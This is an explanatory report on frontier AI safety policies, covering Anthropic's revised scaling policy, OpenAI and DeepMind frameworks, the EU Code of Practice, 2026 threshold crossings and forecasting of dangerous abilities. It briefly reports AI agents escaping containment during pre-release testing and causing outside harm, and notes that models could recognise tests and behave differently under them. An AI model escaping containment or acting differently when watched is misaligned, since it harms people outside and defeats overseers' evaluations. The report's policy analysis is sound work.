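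Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with no fixed compute trigger. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

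Abilities can change more between two reports when progress is faster. As an illustration, the policy describes a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. On the invented curve, an ability at 5% would reach 36% after six months at the baseline rate and 86% at the doubled rate. Reporting on a fixed schedule therefore gives the least protection when progress speeds up, although the extra analyses should catch some of the change.

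Anthropic now has a separate threshold for when the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. To apply it, the company has to forecast how fast progress would otherwise have been. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities fell sharply within three months, so it could be hard to tell a real acceleration from a revised estimate. Anthropic writes that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

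Anthropic also promises less in the new policy. It commits to delaying development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. Otherwise, it says it would strongly consider a pause. It argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in the company's new roadmap are not hard commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays Nathan Calvin's sharper objection that Anthropic abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about the risks. This is a fair description of the text, but it is less clear that the old promise would have worked, since the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

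OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework replaces the twofold trigger with a list of the kinds of system that need testing, such as new frontier models and agents that substantially advance what AI can do. It requires safeguards before release for systems that reach its High level of dangerous ability, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for regular testing, with early-warning thresholds set below the dangerous level.

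The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains the clearest forecasting duty. Developers who sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must also add a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and improvements after the assessment. The Code leaves the size of the margin and the timing of the lighter tests between full assessments to the developers, so the rules depend on good forecasts.

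### The thresholds crossed in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because the company could not rule that level out. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the top level.

The ratings alone can't show whether moving up a full level in seven months was a jump, because they record only when OpenAI decided that a model had passed, or might have passed, a threshold. Fast, fairly steady growth is enough to explain the change. At the rate AISI estimated in February, which later models exceeded, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow about 2.8 times in seven months. AISI's tests had become too easy to show whether there was also a jump.

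The precautionary rating in February shows the approach working as intended, because OpenAI's uncertainty about the model's abilities was enough to trigger the safeguards. This kind of rule is a sensible response to both sudden jumps in ability and ambiguous tests, though it gives developers a reason to prefer tests that are likely to give clear, reassuring results.

The fourth assumption failed more plainly. In the summer of 2026, containment failed and AI agents that OpenAI was testing before release caused harm outside the company. Testing more often would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. It also didn't require an unforeseen ability, since cyber tests look for the ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI has since proposed that a training run should continue only if there is a safety case for it, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that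 the risks are acceptable.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess the risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safeguards. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay.

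In 2026, tests became too easy for the best models, thresholds proved ambiguous, and harm came before release. Public evidence doesn't point to sudden jumps as the cause of these problems, but developers still take the possibility of jumps seriously. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale and that models could recognise tests more often than the company believes. Such models could behave differently under test, which would undermine the results even if their abilities had grown smoothly.

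Assessing a model before training it avoids the risk that testing itself causes harm, but there is no finished model to test yet, so the developer has to rely on a forecast. Suppose the last model succeeded at a dangerous task 5% of the time and the next will use ten times the compute. The forecast is 89% if the log-odds of success rise by 5 with each tenfold increase in compute, and 28% if they rise by 2. The developer can't work out which slope is right from a series of smaller models that all fail at the task.
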